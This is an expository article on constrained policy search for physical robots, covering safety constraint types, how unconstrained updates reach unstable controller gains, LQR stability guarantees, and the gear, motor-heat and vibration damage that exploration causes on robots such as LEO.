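# Safe reinforcement learning through constrained policy search on physical robots

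## Policies, returns and three kinds of safety constraint

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, keeping whatever earns a higher numerical score. Policy search is a form of reinforcement learning common in robotics. The program changes the numbers inside a robot's controller, runs the robot, and uses the score to choose the next change. A bad trial wastes only a little computing time in simulation but can break a gear on a physical robot, and plain policy search doesn't rule such trials out. Constrained policy search adds limits, which may apply to the numbers in the controller, to the average harm the controller does, or to each movement.

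### The controller and its score

A robot's controller receives the state (joint angles, velocities, perhaps the position of an object) and outputs an action, the command sent to the motors. The policy, written π, is the rule that maps states to actions, and the policy parameters, written θ, are the numbers that determine this rule.

The plainest case is a proportional-derivative (PD) controller. For one joint with angle y, velocity v and target angle g, it computes

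a = K(g − y) − Dv

The first term acts like a spring that pulls the joint towards its target, and the second like a damper that slows it down. The multipliers K and D are the PD gains, and here they are the only parameters in θ. In *Projected Natural Actor-Critic*, Thomas, Dabney and colleagues used a controller with just two gains to balance a simulated uBot-5, a University of Massachusetts Amherst mobile robot with arms.

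The largest policies are neural networks. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained networks for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. The network outputs target joint angles fifty times a second, and a lower-level PD controller tracks them. Here θ is the set of network weights, which can number in the millions. Nobody can predict the effect of changing a single weight the way an engineer can roughly predict what doubling K will do to an elbow. This difference determines which kinds of constraint are practical for which controllers.

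One trial of a policy is a rollout, a sequence of states and actions from a starting pose to the end of the task. At every time step a reward function assigns a number, which might include a penalty for distance from the target and another for energy use. The sum R of these rewards over the rollout is the return. Often a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is at most 1, to reduce the weight of later rewards. Because starting poses and disturbances vary, the same policy parameters θ earn different returns on different trials, so policy search tries to maximize the expected return J(θ) = E[R | θ]. J(θ) can't be measured exactly, but averaging the returns of several rollouts gives an estimate. *A Survey on Policy Search for Robotics* (Deisenroth, Neumann and Peters, 2013) notes that each rollout on a real robot typically needs some human supervision and that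 repeated trials wear out non-industrial robots.

### Exploration noise and the policy gradient

Policy search adds exploration noise to the actions or to the controller's parameters, because running the same controller every time would provide no information about the alternatives.

With action noise, the program adds a fresh random number to every motor command. A joint controlled at 100 steps a second can therefore get up to 100 small jumps in torque per second. The arm's inertia smooths out most of them, so they shake the motor but barely affect the movement, and hence the return. Deisenroth and colleagues warn that such noise can damage the robot. With parameter noise, the program usually draws a slightly different θ before the rollout and holds it until the end, so the joint is a little stiffer or softer for the whole trial and moves smoothly. They find that noise held fixed over a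 rollout, or varied only slowly, often works better on real robots, though in their experience noise at every step sometimes keeps the search from getting stuck in a poor local optimum. Parameter noise can still be dangerous, because the robot runs the gains that the program drew, and these can be unsafe even when the average of the draws is harmless.

The policy gradient, ∇J(θ), is the direction in which a small change of θ raises the expected return fastest. A basic update takes a step that way, θ + α∇J(θ), where the learning rate α sets the step's length. The likelihood-ratio method estimates the gradient from rollouts with action noise:

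∇J(θ) = E[ (R − b) · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability density of action aₜ in state sₜ, and b is a baseline, such as the average return, which reduces the variance of the estimate without biasing it. For each action in a rollout, the estimator computes the change of θ that would have made that action more likely. It adds up these changes, multiplies the sum by the rollout's return minus the baseline, and averages the results over rollouts.

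For the PD joint with noise ε of variance σ² added to the torque, the term for the gain K is ε(g − y)/σ². If the noise pushed the joint harder towards its target, the estimate raises K when the rollout scored above the baseline and lowers K when it scored below.

The gradient formula contains no model of the robot's physics. The probability of a rollout is a product of policy terms and physics terms. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the physics terms drop out of the derivative because they do not depend on θ. This makes the method convenient, since accurate models of robots are hard to get. It also means that the update uses no information about how much load a gearbox can bear unless someone writes it into the reward.

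### The Fisher matrix and the natural gradient

Steps of equal length in θ can have very unequal effects. If the joint's position error is typically 0.1 radians and its velocity 1 radian per second, adding one unit to D changes the torque ten times as much as adding one unit to K. The Fisher matrix records how strongly each small parameter change alters the probabilities of the actions:

F(θ) = E[ ∇ log π(a | s) ∇ log π(a | s)ᵀ ]

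For a small change δ, the number δᵀFδ is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new policies, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. In the example, the entry for D is a hundred times the entry for K because the effects are squared.

The natural gradient is F⁻¹∇J(θ), the policy gradient multiplied by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix F. It takes longer steps along parameters that hardly affect the actions and shorter ones along parameters that affect them a lot, so expressing a gain in different units doesn't alter the resulting change in behaviour. Deisenroth and colleagues compare the two gradients on a controller with one gain and an adjustable noise variance. The ordinary gradient reduced the noise quickly and so stopped exploring, while the natural gradient reduced it gradually and found the best solution sooner.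 A natural gradient step can still be unsafe, because F measures change in the actions, and close to the edge of stability even a small change in the actions can topple a robot.

### Where a constraint can sit

In this example, an elbow joint has a mechanical stop at 1.3 radians, and the engineer wants to keep the joint angle below 1.2 radians. A rollout lasts 500 time steps.

The engineer can constrain the parameters so that the search uses only values of θ in a given set Θ, such as gains with K between 10 and 60 and D of at least 2. Thomas and colleagues write limits of this kind as linear inequalities, Aθ ≤ b. Checking them takes no rollout, because the program only has to compare a few numbers before any current reaches the motor. If an update lands outside Θ, a projection moves it to the nearest point inside. The constraint rules out K = 70 even if that gain would be harmless. It doesn't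 limit what the arm does under the allowed gains, so the arm can still hit the stop when someone sets the target at 1.4 radians or shoves the forearm, and the protection depends on what the engineer knew when she chose the limits.

Safety constraints are hard to write directly on a neural network's weights. *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) defines the safe set as all weights θ whose policies are safe, but notes that this set is in general not convex. The midpoint between two safe settings of the weights may therefore be unsafe, and no short list of linear inequalities describes such a region.

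Alternatively, she can constrain the expected cost of a rollout. This calls for a cost function c, separate from the reward, and a limit d. The resulting problem is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP):

maximise J(θ) subject to E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

Let the cost be 1 for each time step that the elbow spends beyond 1.2 radians, with no discounting, and let the limit d be 5. Any gains are acceptable if the average cost per rollout is at most 5. A policy that overshoots for five steps in every rollout passes. A policy that stays within 1.2 radians in 99 rollouts but presses against the stop for all 500 steps of the hundredth also passes, because its average cost is 5. A policy that overshoots slightly for six steps in every rollout fails, though it may well damage the hardware least.

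Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the popularity of expected-cost constraints to cost having the same mathematical form as return. Replacing the return R with total cost in the likelihood-ratio formula gives the gradient of the expected cost, so existing learning code needs little change.

If the engineer is worried about the robot leaning on the stop even once, she can limit the probability that a rollout contains any violation. Such a chance constraint, set at 2%, accepts the policy that fails once in a hundred rollouts and rejects the one that overshoots every time. The probability of at least one violation never exceeds the expected number of violations, so setting d to 0.02 in the CMDP also enforces the 2% chance constraint. However, it rejects the policy that fails once in a hundred rollouts, because that policy's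 expected count of 5 is far above 0.02. Mestres and colleagues prove a version of this implication and stress that the two problems are not equivalent. They still used a cumulative cost in their own experiments, because the all-or-nothing signal of the chance constraint tended to stall learning.

The third kind of constraint applies at each time step. The engineer requires that the angle stay below 1.2 radians and the torque below, say, 20 newton-metres at each of the 500 steps. Gains that would be unsafe on their own are now acceptable if something else keeps the commands within bounds, but exceeding either limit at a single step violates the constraint, even if the other 499 steps are within bounds.

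*Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) divides per-step constraints into explicit ones, which a program can check with a formula, and implicit ones, for which it must learn a function that predicts whether an action is acceptable. The torque limit is explicit. The angle limit is less simple because the elbow needs room to brake. If the elbow is at 1.1 radians, moving outward at 3 radians per second, and can brake at 30 radians per second squared at most, it needs 0.15 radians to stop and will pass the 1.2-radian limit whatever the next action is. A safety filter, which replaces unsafe actions before the robot executes them, would have had to intervene earlier.

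Wachi and colleagues show that a limit on total cost can be converted into a limit on each step if the total must stay under the limit in every rollout, not just on average. The conversion tracks the remaining budget and requires that no step cost more than what is left. With a budget of five, the elbow may overshoot on at most five steps.

### What a guarantee covers

A proof that the final policy is safe may not cover the policies tried during the search. In the balancing task of Thomas and colleagues, the unconstrained search ended with safe gains, but in the one run that they plot, the simulated robot fell over four times before the search found them. Unsafe policies during the search hardly matter when a policy is trained in simulation and installed afterwards, but they are the main concern when training happens on the robot.

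In their survey, Wachi and colleagues list more than forty methods and mark whether each has a proof of safety during training or only after convergence. Most methods with per-step constraints have a proof for training. Many of the best-known CMDP methods have neither, including, according to the survey, the algorithm from *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017). That paper, however, claims to present the first policy search algorithm for CMDPs that guarantees constraint satisfaction throughout training for any class of policy, including neural networks. Mestres and colleagues agree with the survey. The disagreement probably arises because a theorem can assume that updates are computed from exact gradients and costs, while on a robot both must be estimated from a limited number of rollouts.

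Guarantees also differ in strength. A guarantee in expectation limits only an average, so it can permit rare violations, such as the elbow that leans on the stop once in a hundred rollouts. In a guarantee with high probability, the probability can be over what happens in one rollout, as in the chance constraint above, or over the samples used to update the policy, as is common in proofs about learning. The main safety result of Mestres and colleagues is of the second kind. If the estimates behind one update are misleading with probability at most p, a bound on the constraint violation holds for all the policies across n updates with probability at least 1 − np. For 1,000 updates and p = 0.00001, that is 99%. But when the constraint is a CMDP limit, the bound still applies to an expected cost, so a single rollout can go badly even if the samples were good and the bound holds.

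The strictest form requires the constraint to hold at every step with probability one. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies this requirement during training as well, for uses such as planetary exploration and healthcare, where even one failure may be unacceptable. Wachi and colleagues observe that such constraints usually reduce return. They are also guaranteed to hold only if the assumptions behind them are correct. For example, a filter that assumes the elbow can brake at 30 radians per second squared will start braking at 1.05 radians when the joint moves at 3 radians per second. If wear has reduced the actual deceleration to 20, the elbow comes to rest at 1.275 radians, past the limit and barely short of the stop.

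## How an unconstrained update reaches dangerous parameters

Plain policy search can reach dangerous parameters in five ways. If the score omits damage, the best-scoring parameters may be unsafe. Even if the best parameters are safe, the search may pass through unsafe ones on the way. A step may be too long, or a noisy gradient may point the wrong way. Exploration noise may produce unsafe parameters even when the current ones are safe. Finally, a penalty for failure changes the update only after the robot has failed.

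### A joint with two gains

A joint with only two parameters is enough to show most of this. The joint is hypothetical, and all figures for it are the author's own arithmetic, not published results. It has a moment of inertia of 1 kg·m², so a torque of 1 newton-metre accelerates it by 1 radian per second squared. Let x be its angle measured from the target and v its velocity. Every h = 0.1 seconds the controller sets the torque to

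u = −k_p x − k_d v

The gains k_p and k_d are the K and D of the PD controller above. (Control theory keeps the letter K for a whole matrix of gains.) One time step changes the velocity and then the angle:

v′ = v + hu
x′ = x + hv′

Substituting u gives

v′ = −0.1k_p x + (1 − 0.1k_d)v
x′ = (1 − 0.01k_p)x + 0.1(1 − 0.1k_d)v

The same linear map therefore acts on angle and velocity at every step. The joint is stable, meaning that any error dies out, exactly when both eigenvalues of this map are smaller than 1 in absolute value. Their sum is T = 2 − 0.01k_p − 0.1k_d and their product is P = 1 − 0.1k_d. A standard test for quadratic equations requires 1 − T + P > 0, 1 + T + P > 0 and P < 1. With these values of T and P, the three conditions become

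k_p > 0, k_p + 20k_d < 400, k_d > 0

The stable gains (k_p, k_d) fill a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (400, 0) and (0, 20). Damping normally calms a joint, but k_d has an upper limit here because commands are 0.1 seconds apart. When k_d is near 20, the braking torque acts for so long that it reverses the velocity instead of reducing it. A controller that acted continuously would be stable for all positive gains, and one that acted every 0.01 seconds would have the much looser limit k_p + 200k_d < 40,000.

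The gains (100, 12) lie inside the triangle, because 100 + 240 = 340. With these gains, the system's eigenvalues are about 0.36 and −0.56, so even the slower-fading part of an error shrinks to 0.3% of its original size within a second.

### When the best score is unsafe

Suppose the return is minus the sum of the squared angle errors, and the joint starts at rest, 1 radian from its target. The best gains are then (100, 10), which bring the joint to the target in one step and stop it there in the next. These gains are well inside the stable triangle, but they require the motor to apply 100 newton-metres in one direction for a tenth of a second and 100 in the other direction for the next tenth. That is five times the 20 newton-metres that the engineer allowed the elbow above. Because the return doesn't include torque, even a search that makes no errors ends up at these gains.

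An engineer can add a penalty on torque, which moves the optimum towards softer gains. But she has to guess the penalty's weight, and the penalty has to measure what makes the motion dangerous. In a simulated arm study by Thomas and colleagues, the reward already penalized high muscle stimulation, but the unconstrained search still settled on gains that can cause short spikes of force around the shoulder.

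### Unsafe gains on the way to safe ones

In the balancing study by Thomas and colleagues, the search ends at good parameters but passes through bad ones on the way. The uBot-5 robot has eleven degrees of freedom and often uses its arms while it works, so its controller has to keep it balanced as its upper body moves. Thomas and colleagues used what they call a crude simulation of the robot, with random upper-body movements. A PD controller received the body angle, its rate of change and the target angle, which was always vertical. The search adjusted the controller's two gains to reduce a weighted combination of energy use and mean angle error. Each rollout lasted 20 seconds, but if the robot fell, the rollout ended early with a large penalty.

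The experiment compared two versions of a natural actor-critic, a method that follows the natural gradient using a learned estimate of future reward. One version was unconstrained, and the other projected the gains back into a precomputed region after each update. This region was chosen conservatively, so that the robot should never fall with any gains inside it. Both versions learned for 100 rollouts, and the published learning curves average 20 independent runs.

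Without projection, the gains often left the safe region and the robot fell. In the run with four falls mentioned earlier, presented in the paper as typical, each large penalty quickly drove the gains back into the safe region. With projection, the simulated robot never fell, and the search also ended at safe gains. The optimum was always safe, so a better score would not have prevented the falls. The paper doesn't give the total number of falls over the 20 runs. The absence of falls with projection depends on having a correct safe region at the start.

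The shape of the safe set can make such detours more likely. In the two-gain joint, the stable set is a triangle, so a straight line between two stable settings never leaves it. Sets of safe network weights generally lack this property, and sets of stable gains can lack it too. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Fazel, Ge and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of a linear system with two stable gain matrices whose midpoint is unstable. A search that moved in a straight line from one to the other would have to run controllers that let errors grow without limit.

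### Steps that overshoot

If an update raises the gains from (100, 12) to (140, 16), k_p + 20k_d becomes 460 and the eigenvalues are about 0.42 and −1.42. The part of the error associated with the first eigenvalue fades, but the other part changes sign and grows by a factor of 1.42 at every step, so it grows about 34-fold in one second.

If the joint starts at rest, 0.1 radians off target, the next five errors are −0.04, 0.10, −0.12, 0.18 and −0.26 radians. The torque producing them rises from 14 to 75 newton-metres. An update half as large would have put the gains at (120, 14), exactly on the stability boundary, and any smaller update would have been stable. The gradient may have pointed in a good direction for small changes, but it gives the slope only at the current gains.

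Neural-network policies have similar drops. Sullivan, Terry and colleagues (2022), in *Cliff Diving*, followed the policy gradient outward from networks saved during training on simulated benchmarks and measured the return along the way. In almost every benchmark they found occasional "cliffs", where the return holds steady or rises for a short distance and then falls sharply. The most extreme cliffs occurred in easy tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. One would expect this if the cliff is the edge of stability, although the paper doesn't test this explanation.

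One experiment tested whether cliffs, or sharp drops in return, affect learning. It compared 12 saved networks whose gradient pointed at a cliff with 12 whose gradient did not, measuring each network's average return over 1,000 rollouts before and after brief training with A2C or PPO. A2C, which puts no explicit limit on how far an update can move the policy, lost return at the cliffs in all eight settings tested. In one setting it lost 7.0% at the cliffs and gained 4.4% away from them. PPO clips updates that would change the action probabilities too much, and its return at the cliffs never changed by more than 0.2%. But its return changed by at most 0.4% away from the cliffs too, so it may have avoided the drop partly because its updates barely changed the policy. Some step sizes were also deliberately raised so that updates would reach the cliffs, so the experiment shows that overshooting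 can happen, but not how often it does in ordinary training.

Even short steps can lead to dangerous parameters if they repeatedly go in the wrong direction. Sullivan and colleagues cite earlier plots by Ilyas and colleagues in which gradients estimated from few samples were rarely better than random directions. Estimates on a robot will usually come from few samples because every sample requires a rollout.

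### Exploration noise across the boundary

The search can run bad gains without making a bad update. Suppose the current gains are k_p = 100 and k_d = 12, and the program explores by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3 to k_d alone. With k_p at 100, the joint becomes unstable once k_d passes 15, which is one standard deviation above its current value. About 16% of rollouts therefore run an unstable controller, and the chance of at least one unstable rollout in 20 is 97%.

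Halving the noise lowers the share of unstable draws to 2.3%, but 20 rollouts still have a 37% chance of including at least one. Gaussian noise has no maximum, so reducing it further makes unstable draws rarer without ruling them out. Reducing the noise also slows learning, because the program compares controllers that behave almost alike.

Noise added to the torque doesn't change the gains, so it can't make this joint unstable. But it shakes the joint, and the shaking lasts longer near the boundary. At k_d = 12, the slower-fading part of a jolt shrinks to 56% of its size at each step, while at k_d = 14.9 it shrinks only to 99%, so new jolts add to old ones. Like Deisenroth and colleagues, Raffin, Kober and Stulp (2020) worry in *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning* that noise redrawn at every step can damage a robot. They tied the noise to the robot's state and redrew it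 only periodically, which let them train directly on an elastic tendon-driven robot, a four-legged robot and a radio-controlled car.

*Fade to... Red?* (2026) tests another remedy, "red" noise, in which each value resembles the one before. It reduced jerk during training and was smoother and more efficient than the method of Raffin and colleagues. Once training ends, the robot runs the policy without noise, so an engineer can't judge how rough the training was from how smoothly the finished controller moves. Red noise may also protect the gears but still drive the joint into its stop, because a push that keeps its direction for half a second moves an arm further than one that reverses at every step.

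### Penalties that arrive after the fall

Subtracting a large penalty from the return whenever the robot fails doesn't change the estimated gradient until a completed rollout contains a failure, because the likelihood-ratio formula above uses only the returns of completed rollouts. With the smaller noise in the joint example, the first unstable draw comes on average at the 44th rollout, and the program may have been moving towards the boundary until then.

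When a failure occurs, a penalty meant to keep the search away from one dangerous region can push it into another. Suppose nine rollouts return −1 each and a tenth, with a penalty of 1,000, returns −1,001. The average is −101, so relative to this baseline the nine good rollouts score +100 and the failure scores −900. If returns normally differ by about 0.1, the next update may be a thousand or more times larger than usual, and it depends heavily on the random noise the robot received in those ten rollouts.

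A penalty also makes the reward discontinuous, because a tiny change in behaviour decides whether the penalty applies. *Zero Collapse* (2026) studies learning under a discontinuous reward on a task unrelated to robots. With fixed-rate updates, learning improved at first and then collapsed. Limiting the size of the updates helped in several configurations. But the learned estimate of future reward ranked actions on either side of the jump in reward in the wrong order, and smaller updates could not correct that.

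Thomas and colleagues used a penalty in the balancing task. It corrected the policy, but only after falls, which are acceptable for a simulated robot. They add that a penalty of any size is impractical where a single failure is unacceptable.

### When the cost itself acts as a barrier

There is a well-studied class of problems in which an unconstrained search does stay inside the stable set. In the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), the dynamics are linear, x′ = Ax + Bu, where x now stands for the whole state. The controller is u = −Kx with a matrix of gains K, and the aim is to minimise the cost

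C(K) = E[ Σₜ (xₜᵀQxₜ + uₜᵀRuₜ) ]

The matrices Q and R weight error and effort, and the sum runs over infinitely many time steps. The two-gain joint fits this description if its score includes effort as well as error. With unstable gains, the errors grow forever and the cost is infinite. As stable gains approach the edge of the stable region, errors take longer to die out, so the cost rises without bound before the search reaches it.

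Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Theoretical Foundation of Policy Optimization for Learning Control Policies*, explain why gradient descent can keep a controller stable without a projection. If the initial gains K₀ are stable, all gains whose cost is no higher than C(K₀) form a closed, bounded set inside the stable region. On this set the curvature of the cost has a finite maximum, L. A descent step along the exact gradient with a learning rate below 2/L never raises the cost, so the new gains stay in the set and are therefore stable. The same argument applies to every later step.

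Fazel and colleagues had proved in 2018 that such a search also reaches the best possible gains, even though the problem is not convex. The reason is that the cost can exceed its minimum only by a fixed multiple of the squared gradient, so the search can't stall in a poor local optimum. For the natural gradient they give an explicit learning rate:

η = 1 / (‖R‖ + ‖B‖² C(K₀)/μ)

Here μ measures how widely the starting states vary. A robot whose first controller is barely stable has a high starting cost C(K₀) and so has to learn in smaller steps.

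The two-gain joint shows how much of this depends on exact, infinite sums. The table gives the sum of squared angle errors when k_p stays at 100 and the joint starts at rest, 1 radian from its target.

| k_d | Cost over ten steps after the start | Cost over infinitely many steps |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| 14.9 | 1.97 | 5.1 |
| 14.99 | 2.10 | 43 |
| 15.1 (unstable) | 2.28 | infinite |

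In the right-hand column, the cost rises to infinity at k_d = 15. In the middle column it rises only gently, and the unstable controller's cost is just 16% higher than that of the stable one at k_d = 14.9. Real rollouts end, so the robot can measure only finite-horizon costs like those in the middle column. With the usual discount of γ = 0.95, the infinite sum also stays finite at k_d = 15.1, because the discount shrinks later errors faster than they grow. Physical limits bound the cost too, since a joint eventually hits its stop and a fallen robot can't fall further. In the balancing task, a fall ended the rollout and added a large but finite penalty.

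A large step can jump over the barrier even when the gradient is exact. The infinite-horizon cost in the table rises by 0.05 per unit of k_d at k_d = 12, and by 42 per unit at k_d = 14.9. With a learning rate of 0.5, an update would barely change the gain at 12, but at 14.9 it would lower the gain by 21, across the triangle to about −6, where the damping term speeds the joint up. The learning rate therefore has to suit the steepest place the search might reach, and an engineer who tunes it in the middle of the triangle will probably set it too high. *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (2026) addresses the same problem for a cost averaged over many possible versions of the dynamics. It sets a maximum cost, then derives the step size from the smoothness of the cost function below that level.

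Without a model of the robot, the program also has to estimate the gradient. A common method is to run slightly altered gains, K plus a small random matrix, and measure how the cost changes. Hu and colleagues point out that every altered controller must also be stable, so the search can't start at the edge of the stable region. They add that the estimates have both bias and variance, so the proof for exact gradients no longer applies directly. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Model-free Policy Gradient Methods for LQR with Stochastic Data* (2025) notes that no finite number of rollouts gives an exact gradient. In its analysis, a noisier system requires smaller steps.

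Theorists have still recovered much of the protection. Fazel and colleagues gave a version for sampled gradients that holds with high probability if the rollouts are numerous and long enough and the perturbations are small enough. The method in *(Cheap) Stochastic Policy Gradient Converges with High Probability for Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Li and Xie, 2026) requires only two rollouts per update, which start from the same state and use gains altered by equal amounts in opposite directions. If the first controller is stable and the steps shrink on a set schedule, all the controllers over n updates are stable with probability at least 1 − 2nδ, where δ is a small number chosen in advance. For 1,000 updates and δ = 0.000001, that probability is at least 99.8%. The rollouts need not be very long, because their required length grows only with the logarithm of the desired accuracy.

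This answers the claim that unconstrained search is bound to leave the stable set, but it is hard to use. The schedule and the size of the perturbations depend on constants such as how far the gains can change and still be sure to remain stable. These constants depend on the dynamics, which the program was not supposed to need. If the constants are wrong and one controller becomes unstable, the theory provides no way to restore stability, and Li and Xie write that nothing can be said about the estimated gradient from then on.

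The barrier can also be missing outside the standard problem. Hu and colleagues describe a robust-control problem in which the cost may stay finite up to the edge of the allowed set, so a falling cost doesn't guarantee that the gains stay in the set. *Action-Dependent Policies for Multi-Agent Linear Quadratic Regulation* (2026) proves that in its problem, where several controllers act together, the cost need not grow without bound and the set of stable gains splits into separate pieces. Adding a regularisation term restores the barrier in that problem, but the pieces stay separate. A search that starts in the wrong piece can't reach the best gains in small steps without crossing unstable ones.

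Even where the barrier is intact, it marks only the edge of stability. A larger R penalizes high torques more heavily, but the cost stays finite at 20 newton-metres and at the angle of a mechanical stop. The gains (100, 10) are stable, and an exact LQR search could pass through them without violating any theorem, despite the torques of 100 newton-metres.

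## What unsafe policies do to motors, gears and joints

Learned controllers damage hardware mainly in four ways: torque reversals hammer the gear teeth, current heats the motors, high gains make the joints vibrate, and falls and footsteps put external loads on the joints. Even a stable motion can strain the gearbox, for example with a torque of 100 newton-metres that reverses a tenth of a second later. Much of the measured evidence comes from small robots, and the most detailed study of gear damage is more than a decade old.

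### Torque reversals and gear teeth

Gears need a small gap between their teeth, called backlash, to turn freely. The teeth stay in contact while the torque keeps its direction. When the torque reverses, the motor accelerates across the gap until the teeth collide on their opposite faces. Exploration noise redrawn at every step causes many of these impacts. If the joint needs almost no torque and the noise is symmetric, about half of all steps reverse the torque. A policy that switches between full forward and full reverse causes the same impacts even without exploration noise.

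In *Learning while preventing mechanical failure due to random motions* (2013), Meijdam calculated the force of the blow for LEO, a two-legged robot at Delft University of Technology. An elastic coupling sits between each of LEO's gearboxes and the limb it drives. The calculation ignores friction and treats the limb as much heavier to turn than the motor. The motor torque T then does work across the gap β and across the twist φ of the coupling, which stores all of this work like a spring of stiffness k:

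T(β + φ) = ½kφ²

The peak torque on the last gear is kφ. Solving for it gives

T_peak = T + √(T² + 2Tβk)

LEO's hip has a gap of 0.01 radians and a stiffness of 106 newton-metres per radian. A reversal at full voltage, which produces about 2.5 newton-metres, therefore loads the last gear with 5.8 newton-metres. A reversal at a third of that voltage loads it with 2.4 newton-metres.

Neither blow breaks a tooth at once, but each uses up part of the tooth's fatigue life. In Meijdam's fitted curve for aluminium, the number of blows a tooth survives falls with roughly the 3.8th power of the stress, so doubling the stress cuts the tooth's life by a factor of 14. By these formulas, one reversal at full voltage does as much damage as about 30 reversals at a third of that voltage.

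Meijdam then tested real gearboxes of LEO's type on a bench. Each motor swung a pendulum that was about as hard to turn as LEO's leg, and a program set the motor's voltage to one of seven evenly spaced levels 20 times a second. In the first test, the program chose each level at random. Three gearboxes failed, after 11,220, 11,940 and 13,380 seconds, an average of about 3.4 hours. In the second test, the voltage could stay the same or move by one level at each step. Both gearboxes tested this way were still working when he stopped them after more than 17 hours. The two tests used the same maximum voltage and nearly the same average torque, so the difference comes from how abruptly the torque changed. Five gearboxes are a small sample, but the shortest run in the second test was more than four times as long as the longest in the first.

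The formula was much less reliable for predicting actual lifetimes. It predicted that random commands would break a gearbox after 99 seconds, and a refined version predicted 298 seconds, which was still about 40 times too short. Meijdam therefore used the formula only to compare ways of choosing actions.

### Why LEO broke after five minutes

LEO could walk for more than eight hours under a preprogrammed controller. When it was improving an existing gait, something broke about every half hour, and when it was learning from scratch, about every five minutes. It learned with SARSA, a method that estimates the value of every action in every state, and usually took the action with the highest value. Untried actions started with optimistic values, so the robot began by trying them more or less at random. SARSA is not policy search in the strict sense, but a gearbox responds only to the sequence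 of torques, and a noisy policy can produce the same sequence.

The bench test casts doubt on the claim in *Evaluation of physical damage associated with action selection strategies in reinforcement learning* (Koryakovskiy, Vallery and colleagues, 2017) that the five-minute failures were a direct result of large and rapidly changing torques. Random commands took over three hours to break a gearbox in that test, even though the voltage was higher and the coupling stiffer than in LEO's hip. Meijdam concluded that random motions contributed little to the five-minute figure and suggested falls and footsteps as the likelier cause, though he noted that random motions could explain why the hip gearboxes failed most often. If the bench figure carried over directly to the robot, random reversals would account for about 2.5% of the damage, and removing them would add only eight seconds to the five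 minutes.

Meijdam proposed PADA (previous action-dependent action), which lets the program choose only the previous voltage or one of its neighbours. In the project's best-known result, a simulation, PADA raised LEO's predicted time between failures from 362 to about 39,000 seconds, a factor of 108, without a clear loss in walking performance. The 362-second prediction is close to the five minutes seen on the robot, but this is probably a coincidence, because the formula behind it was wrong by a factor of more than 100 on the bench and leaves out falls. PADA never ran on LEO itself because the hardware was too delicate for the test.

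Koryakovskiy and colleagues measured gear fatigue and counted falls. They compared nine exploration methods, with 50 learning runs each, on a simulated LEO because the experiment would have kept damaging the real robot. The table shows seven of the nine methods. A fatigue value of 1 means that one gear has worn out. "Correlated noise" is the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, in which each random value stays close to the one before.

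| Exploration method | Gear fatigue | Falls | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the best-valued action | 69 | 1,984 | 1,908 |
| Random action in 5% of steps | 79 | 3,529 | 2,109 |
| Correlated noise in 5% of steps | 63 | 2,098 | 2,012 |
| Correlated noise at every step | 58 | 15,919 | 3,501 |
| PADA, one voltage level per step | 1.9 | 5,099 | 1,824 |
| PADA, up to two levels per step | 4.9 | 2,962 | 1,930 |
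| PADA, one level, with correlated noise | 2.9 | 12,435 | 2,811 |

PADA nearly eliminated gear fatigue but let the robot fall 44% more often than ordinary random exploration did. Koryakovskiy and colleagues suggest that catching a fall sometimes requires a sudden reversal, which PADA forbids. When the action could change by two levels per step, falls dropped by 42% while fatigue rose, which supports this explanation. Compared with ordinary random exploration, this looser version caused one-sixteenth of the fatigue and 16% fewer falls, but its return was about 8% lower.

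The absolute fatigue values call for the same caution as Meijdam's forecasts, because they come from a similar calculation. The table also doesn't show how many reversals do as much harm as one fall. Koryakovskiy and colleagues recommend limiting the change in voltage for a robot with aluminium gears and good padding. If falls do more harm than reversals, they recommend methods that let the program react freely.

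### Motor heat

A motor's torque is proportional to its current, but the heat in its windings grows with the square of the current. LEO's motors have a resistance of 8.3 ohms. One of them, blocked at the full 10.7 volts, produces nearly 14 watts of heat inside a 72-gram housing, compared with 1.5 watts at a third of that voltage.

Because of the square, exploration noise heats a motor even when it averages out to zero. For a torque with mean ū and variance σ²,

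average heat ∝ ū² + σ²

Suppose a joint needs 1 newton-metre to hold up a forearm, and the noise alternately adds and subtracts 2. The torque switches between 3 and −1, so its average is still 1, but the motor produces five times the heat.

With random commands, the bench motors settled at about 75 °C, close to the 80 °C at which this type of motor overheats, but when changes in the commands were limited, they settled at about 55 °C. The average size of the commanded torque was almost the same in both tests, and Meijdam suspected that the motor's own movement made the difference. A turning motor generates a voltage that opposes the supply and so reduces the current. Limiting the changes produced larger, slower swings of the pendulum, which gave this voltage time to build up, whereas random commands mostly made the motor shake in place.

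A policy can also overheat a motor without any noise. An elbow motor draws a large current if it presses the joint against its stop for all 500 steps of a rollout, and so does a knee motor that holds a robot in a deep crouch. Motors usually take minutes to heat up, while many rollouts last only seconds. A temperature penalty may therefore fall on whichever policy is running when the motor gets hot, even if earlier policies did most of the heating.

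### Vibration from high gains

A high gain turns a small measurement error into a large torque. LEO's motors measure angles in steps of 0.29 degrees, or 0.005 radians. Suppose the two-gain joint had such a sensor and computed its velocity from successive readings. If the reading flickered by one step while the joint stood still, the computed velocity would be 0.05 radians per second, and with k_d = 12 the torque would jump by 0.6 newton-metres. With commands every 0.01 seconds instead of every 0.1, the jump would be 6 newton-metres. Faster commands allow a wider range of stable gains but amplify this noise, so even a controller well within the stable range can rattle the gears.

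A neural network has no gain parameter, but its output can change as steeply with its input as a high-gain controller's. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, using a task with no inertia or noise in which the best action is to move by the remaining distance to the target. The learned policies tended to jump between two extreme actions and so oscillated around the target. The usual training objective doesn't reward smoothness, and switching between extremes reaches the target quickly.

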